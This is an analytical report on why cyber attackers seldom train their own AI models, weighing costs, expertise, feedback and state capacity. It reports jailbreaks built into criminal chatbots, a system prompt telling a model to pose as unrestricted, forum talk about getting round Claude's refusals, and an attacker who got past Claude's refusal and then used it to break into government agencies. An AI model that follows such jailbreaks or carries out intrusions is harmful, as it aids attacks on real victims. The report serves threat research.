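Security companies sell protection, so they have reason to make criminals sound advanced. Flashpoint, for example, warns about hidden AI development alongside advice to buy the kind of underground intelligence it sells. The same incentive makes a lack of reports somewhat more informative, because a company that recovered a criminal's reinforcement learning system would have a remarkable discovery to announce and few commercial reasons to keep it quiet for long.

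AI companies have more mixed interests. A company that reports catching an attacker shows that its monitoring works, but also admits that the attacker was using its product. Evidence that criminals train open-weight models might benefit a company that keeps its weights private, and a company that releases its weights might not want to look for it.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its dispute with the Chinese companies, though that doesn't make the account of the relayed requests false. Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorized distillation shortens competitors' development time and may let them charge less. According to 林, Klein also acknowledged that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models.

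Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so readers may overestimate how capable the average attacker is. But a company that picks its most novel cases would probably include an attacker who had trained a model by reinforcement learning, unless it had a reason to keep the case secret.

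Somebody may know of a case that the public does not. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries and specific biological agents, partly to protect scientists who may have meant no harm. It also shares some findings privately with governments and other companies. An intelligence agency that discovers a rival's training project may keep quiet so it can keep watching, and an agency with its own project has even less reason to disclose it.

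### Putting numbers on the silence

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a lack of reports should change an estimate. Suppose the starting estimate, or prior, is a 20% chance that an attacker has privately trained a model on outcomes. This means that an attacker has done so in 20 of 100 equally plausible versions of the world.

Now suppose that investigators have a 50% chance of finding and publishing such a case. Ten of the 20 worlds with an attacker would then have no report, and neither would the 80 worlds without an attacker. The attacker would exist in 10 of these 90 worlds, or about 11%.

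If the chance of detection were only 10%, then 18 of the 20 worlds with an attacker would have no report. The attacker would exist in 18 of 98 silent worlds, or about 18%, so the silence would have barely changed the estimate. For a prior p and a detection chance d, the general formula is:

P(activity | no reports) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The table applies it to other starting points.

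| Prior | After silence, if detection was 10% likely | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also assumes that investigators never report a case that didn't happen. It is mainly useful for showing why two people who agree about every published case might still disagree about how likely secret training is. They may start from different priors or have different views of how much investigators can see.

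A detection chance of 10% is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it depends on three steps. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of coming across the operation, a 40% chance of then recognizing that the attacker trained the model, and, if they do, a 50% chance of publishing. Multiplying the three gives 10%.

A lack of reports is also better evidence against a widespread practice than against a single secret project. If ten groups were training models, and investigators had an independent 10% chance of exposing each one, they would have a 65% chance of exposing at least one. A lack of reports would then lower the probability that ten such groups exist from an assumed 20% to about 8%. In practice the chances aren't fully independent, since groups that all keep their models offline would share the same protection, but the difference remains.

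### Criminals and well-funded states

The absence of reports is fairly informative about criminals who sell chatbots, because they have to advertise and anyone who buys access can test the product. Investigators have already exposed Xanthorox and Kriminal as wrappers. If reinforcement learning had become common among such sellers, someone would probably have found a convincing example by now.

The absence of reports is much weaker evidence that no criminal has trained a model for private use. Such a criminal avoids customers and forums, and may attract attention only if he is careless or the police arrest him. But he would also need to keep the secret from associates, and he has fewer ways to protect it than an intelligence agency does.

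A well-funded state can use its own computers, staff with security clearances and a network cut off from the internet. It doesn't need buyers and can save the model for a few valuable targets. So the 10% column may be more realistic here than the 50% column, though either figure is a guess. An estimate for states should depend mostly on other evidence, such as their budgets, their researchers' skills and what the training could achieve.

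States do disclose some of their work. ChatBIT's developers published a paper, and Chinese military institutions have filed patents for other specialized models. Outsiders therefore have some chance of learning about early research, but a government is less likely to allow publication once a project supports real operations.

Using the model would create other risks of discovery. Each break-in gives defenders a chance to trace the attackers' servers, and a long campaign needs more people who might talk. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence that no state has used such a model in many attacks than that no state has trained one and kept it in a laboratory.

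## Why attackers seldom train models

Nearly all the attackers whom investigators have caught relied on models that someone else had trained, though some group may have trained one in secret. Renting a model may be cheaper, and few criminals know how to train one. Many crimes also give poor feedback for a model to learn from, and a better model may not solve the problems that hold an attacker back. Sellers of criminal chatbots can also make money without a custom model. These explanations overlap, and none fits every kind of attacker.

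### Renting is cheaper

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, describes criminals on forums working out what it would take to run their own models. They wanted to avoid moderation, account bans and monitoring. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on how good the model had to be, and expected training to take three to twelve months. They mentioned fine-tuning only as an aspiration. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive."

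Check Point (2026), summarizing the same findings, describes the $5,000 to $50,000 as the cost of hardware. The lower figure would pay for a $100-a-month subscription to a commercial model for 50 months, and the higher one for more than 41 years. A subscriber also gets better models as they come out, while someone who runs models on their own computer may have to buy more memory to use better ones.

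| What the attacker pays for | Price | What $5,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a commercial model | $100 a month | 50 months |
| Resold account meant for verified security teams | $140 to $600 each | 8 to 35 accounts |
| Simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 per attempt | 58 attempts |
| The same attack with GLM-5.2 | About $46 per attempt | 108 attempts |
| The same attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 per attempt | About 4,200 attempts |

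The prices for simulated attacks come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each price is for an attempt that uses 100 million tokens, at the developer's advertised rates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, so an attacker can use one cheaply without owning the computer it runs on. The cheapest model got less far into the network than any other model in the table.

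Account bans complicate the comparison, because an attacker who expects to lose an account can't count on 50 months of access. If each account cost $600 and lasted a month, $5,000 would buy eight months. The account prices in the table come from a forum seller described in ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*. The seller offered accounts from programs that give vetted security professionals fewer restrictions, but ReliaQuest could not fully verify that the accounts were real.

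Other prices have the opposite effect. The same seller advertised API keys at 80% off, and attackers who steal access pay almost nothing for computing. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over other people's exposed models.

Attackers who want to keep their prompts away from a commercial supplier can host a model that somebody else has trained, so privacy isn't a reason to train their own. Privacy is harder to price, but someone who fears prison might gladly pay $5,000 for it.

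The forum estimates are also guesses, and they mix the cost of hosting a model with the cost of training one. Researchers have trained small models with reinforcement learning on four GPUs in a day, and an expert removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500. Criminals may therefore overestimate the cost of modest training, which would deter them as much as if it were actually expensive.

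If price and quality explain most of attackers' behavior, they would use the cheapest model that does the job and train their own only when no existing model is good enough. Most of the evidence fits this prediction. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that abusing commercial models is still the most common route, while self-hosting remains more of an aspiration. The developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool, found that leading commercial models wrote attack code that compiled for about three cents per vulnerability, while code from local models was often broken.

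### Expertise is scarce

On a Russian-language forum that ReliaQuest reviewed, someone asked why nobody had built a capable "AI hacker." Other members answered that it would need to process far more text at once than current models can, that it would still make things up, and that most criminals could not afford it. These objections apply to a very ambitious product, not to fine-tuning a downloaded model for one narrow job. The members were also too pessimistic about automation, since the attackers behind exploit_agent automated whole attacks with existing models.

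Better evidence comes from a much larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, for which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025, later extending the collection to July 2026. They argue that the criminal underground lacks the research skills, funding and equipment to develop new technology, and that legitimate technology companies compete for the same talented people. Criminals are better at adapting what industry has already built. In the threads, most of those who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than tools made for crime.

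Even people who know how to fine-tune a model may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The researchers, for example, used an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, to sort the threads. About 80% of the threads it picked out were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning might have fixed this, but they left it for future work and read thousands of threads themselves.

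Hughes and colleagues base part of their argument about skills on earlier research rather than on the forum threads. They also set out to study underground forums, not organized crime groups or governments, which can hire specialists.

The offenders who retrain image models are the main counterexample. They can do it without a research laboratory because other people have packaged the method into tools that run on ordinary graphics cards. Criminals can also hire people. ReliaQuest saw forum posts seeking help to produce and restructure language models, and in several of the hiring threads it reviewed, more than one person offered to do the work. One seller who claimed two years of AI experience charged from $1,500 to more than $8,000 for a complete product. An advertisement is weak evidence that the seller can train a model, and much of this work is connecting existing models to other software.

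If expertise is the main obstacle, training should spread soon after someone makes it easy, as it did with image models. People with machine-learning jobs would probably start before career hackers do.

### Many crimes give poor feedback

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. Software tests can score code in seconds, but scoring a fraud attempt depends on how the target responds. The target may respond late or never, for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote.

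Ordinary advertising has the same difficulty. Suppose 1% of people who see a shop's first advertisement buy something, compared with 1.2% for its second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the shop would need to show each advertisement to about 43,000 people. Training a model involves many such comparisons, and a model that almost never succeeds produces few successes to learn from.

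The final result of a fraud can also be a misleading training signal. Hughes and colleagues describe administration and "cashing out," or turning a crime into usable money, as major obstacles for criminal businesses. If a bank blocks a payment, the fraud fails even if the message persuaded the victim to pay. A model trained on that result would wrongly learn that the message was unpersuasive.

EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, fits this explanation. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), it used two standard Llama models and a small OpenAI model, and its developers built a jailbreak into the instructions for the Llama models. The digest mentions no training. But the developers might have chosen this setup just because it was cheap.

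A test often shows clearly whether a model has found or exploited a software flaw, so poor feedback can't explain why hackers don't train models for this work. OpenAI used hacking puzzles to train gpt-oss, and GTG-10007 checked its attack code automatically. But a model trained on undefended lab networks like AISI's could learn to attack in ways that a real company would notice at once.

A simpler reason not to train on these tasks may be that AI companies also train their models on programming problems, and attackers benefit when the companies release those models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits on a set of Firefox flaws, while its more powerful successor, Claude Mythos, produced 181. Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than to training for that purpose. An attacker who had spent months improving an older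 model would have fallen far behind anyone with access to Mythos, though Anthropic limited who could use it.

If feedback is the main obstacle, models trained on outcomes should turn up in software exploitation long before they turn up in fraud.

### A better model may not help much

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them, or 3%, on computers that use the company's security software. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had uploaded to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

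The 3% figure is likely to mislead anyone who reads it as the success rate of AI-assisted attacks. A researcher's demonstration that never left the laboratory isn't a failed attack. The study could find malware only on the computers of Unit 42's customers, and its data from those computers ended in June 2025, more than a year before publication. It also counted files rather than affected organizations, so a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations counts as just one of the 12. Most of the others were versions of a single ransomware program, FunkSec. Unit 42's text mentions seven versions, but its list of samples contains eight, the number needed to make 12.

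The study gives some support to the idea that attackers have other problems. Unit 42's software blocked every sample that tried to run on a customer's computer, because the malware behaved like malware regardless of who or what wrote it. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that, at the time of collection, antivirus programs that look for known code missed 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analyzed. These results are compatible because AI can easily produce code that nobody has seen before, but the code must still do something suspicious, such as encrypting a victim's files. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of its samples to known attackers or targeted attacks.

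Malware that requests new code from a model while it runs has further drawbacks. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that the AI company can revoke the malware's API key, and that the same request may produce working code on one computer and an error on another, which makes this approach less predictable than older methods.

The best counter-evidence is attacks in which AI did much of the work. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code for the attacks and GPT-4.1 to analyze what he found. Recovered records show that he entered 1,088 prompts and that AI carried out 5,317 commands. A file count like Unit 42's would probably miss such an attack, because the AI issued commands rather than being delivered as malware. The low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies is another example, though he may have earned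 nothing from the break-ins.

Skilled people may gain even more. One developer built VoidLink, a sophisticated malware system for Linux computers, with a commercial coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The developer produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week, and Check Point first thought that a team had written it. The developer knew a lot about security and gave the AI detailed written plans. The quality of the model mattered a great deal for this work, and a commercially available model was good enough.

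Better models can make it much easier to write code and break into networks without making it easier to turn stolen data into cash. If the difficulty of cashing out is what limits criminals, break-ins should increase faster than criminal profits as AI improves, and criminals will probably spend money on accomplices and stolen passwords before they spend it on training models.

### A brand can sell without a custom model

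Sellers of criminal chatbots profit when customers believe they are buying a custom model, whether or not one exists. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a service whose source code leaked. Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that it ran on an open Mistral model, with a system prompt instructing it to pose as an AI without restrictions. The advertised tools for scanning networks and generating constantly changing viruses did not exist. The chatbot mostly summarized public cybersecurity articles.

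More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. Such services cost from $60 to $700, so even at $60 each, the paying customers would have brought in about $12,000. Training a model would have added to the seller's costs, and customers couldn't easily have checked whether he had done it.

A famous name helps too. ReliaQuest found a copy of WormGPT on sale for $15 or $50 a month, years after the original closed.

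Check Point reports that sales of purpose-built criminal services rose and then fell as the underground became skeptical of their quality. So far, this skepticism seems to have driven away potential customers for better services more than it has pushed sellers to build them. Many buyers go directly to commercial or uncensored models instead.

If branding explains the market, sellers should often change their products' names and underlying models while spending little on either. The WormGPT copies fit that pattern well. Branding doesn't explain the choices of attackers who keep their tools to themselves, because they gain nothing from pretending to have trained a model.

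### What holds back states

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber threats, has long expected training to favor rich states. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, identified expertise, equipment, time, money and good data as the limits on advanced uses of AI. The NCSC called it a "realistic possibility" that some highly capable states already held enough malware to train a model that could write code to evade security filters. In British intelligence, that is a formal term for something short of likely.

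The NCSC announcement *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* cites the National Crime Agency's view that criminals had started to develop generative AI and sell it as a service. The agency may have had unpublished evidence. But most of the services that outside researchers had tested by then were wrappers around existing models, so the sellers may have only claimed to develop their own.

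In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and that most other groups would almost certainly use or repurpose existing models. It also expected that AI would make skilled attackers better at finding unknown flaws if they could fine-tune models or build their own systems for exploiting vulnerabilities.

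These are judgments about who could train a model, not reports that a state has done it. The NCSC draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. It warned that technical surprises were likely, but thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google reported an attack that ran without a person in November 2026, though it may not count as advanced because it used flaws that developers had already fixed.

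Several of the reasons criminals seldom train models don't apply to a large state. An intelligence agency can easily afford $50,000 and can hire machine-learning specialists. It doesn't need to sell chatbots, although a contractor such as GoLaxy may exaggerate its technology to win government business. It also doesn't need to turn stolen documents into money, so better hacking tools could be more useful to it than to a thief. Smaller states may still lack the money or the people.

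Getting feedback is also a smaller obstacle for an agency, because it can build copies of its targets' networks and test attacks on them. It may also have records of its past operations. It still can't know exactly how a foreign security team will react.

The quality of existing models is a better explanation than expense or lack of skill. State-linked groups have got useful work out of Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI's costly attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking produced almost no improvement. But an agency that sends its plans to an American company risks exposing them, so a private model makes the most sense for the most secret operations. Expense and lack of skill are therefore poor reasons to assume that no major state has trained one.

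### Open models are catching up

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Open models therefore trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Russian researchers estimate a gap of five to 13 months.

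Open models can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. UK AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open models will soon repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI and CAISI found that even Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar gap. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since solved some too, but the best closed models remain much more reliable on the hardest tests.

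Many attackers don't need the best model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a local computer, but it doesn't report a test of this. AISI's results give the claim some support, since DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, one of the hacker's two models, on short tasks. But DeepSeek did worse than Opus on the long simulated attack, which is closer to what the hacker was doing.

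Running the strongest open model privately is still expensive. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights. Even at four bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The forum members' highest budget, $50,000, would allow less than $2,800 per GPU, far below the price of such hardware. Training the model would take even more memory.

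Safeguards on commercial models are also changing which models attackers choose. Check Point Research found forum members telling people who wanted to get around Claude's refusals that easy public jailbreaks were gone and that new ones got too many accounts banned. ReliaQuest sees a lasting shift toward uncensored open-weight models, which are weaker but more predictable. The seller of accounts for verified security teams raised his price from $140 to $600, citing high demand, though he had an incentive to claim that. The safeguards are still imperfect, since the attacker in the Mexican case got around Claude's initial refusal.

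Stricter safeguards and better open models both make self-hosting more attractive, but they don't necessarily lead attackers to train models. An attacker who can download a model that already does the job has less reason to improve one. Forum members expected training to take three to twelve months. An attacker who waits that long instead may be able to download a free model as good as today's best commercial ones.

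The shortage of expertise is probably easing faster. The NCSC expected in 2025 that capable open models would make it easier to build similar models and specialized tools. AI can now also help with training, as Claude did for SenseTime. But SenseTime already employed experts, so this doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. A competent programmer with no background in machine learning would gain more from this help than an expert or a beginner would.

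Other forms of attack may grow without custom training. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a newer forecast from the NCSC, which its chief executive gave in a June 2026 speech. The agency expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Existing models can find and exploit many known flaws. Custom training would make more sense for equipment that public models have little information about, if the attacker had a copy of the equipment to test on and could not risk sending queries to someone else's model.
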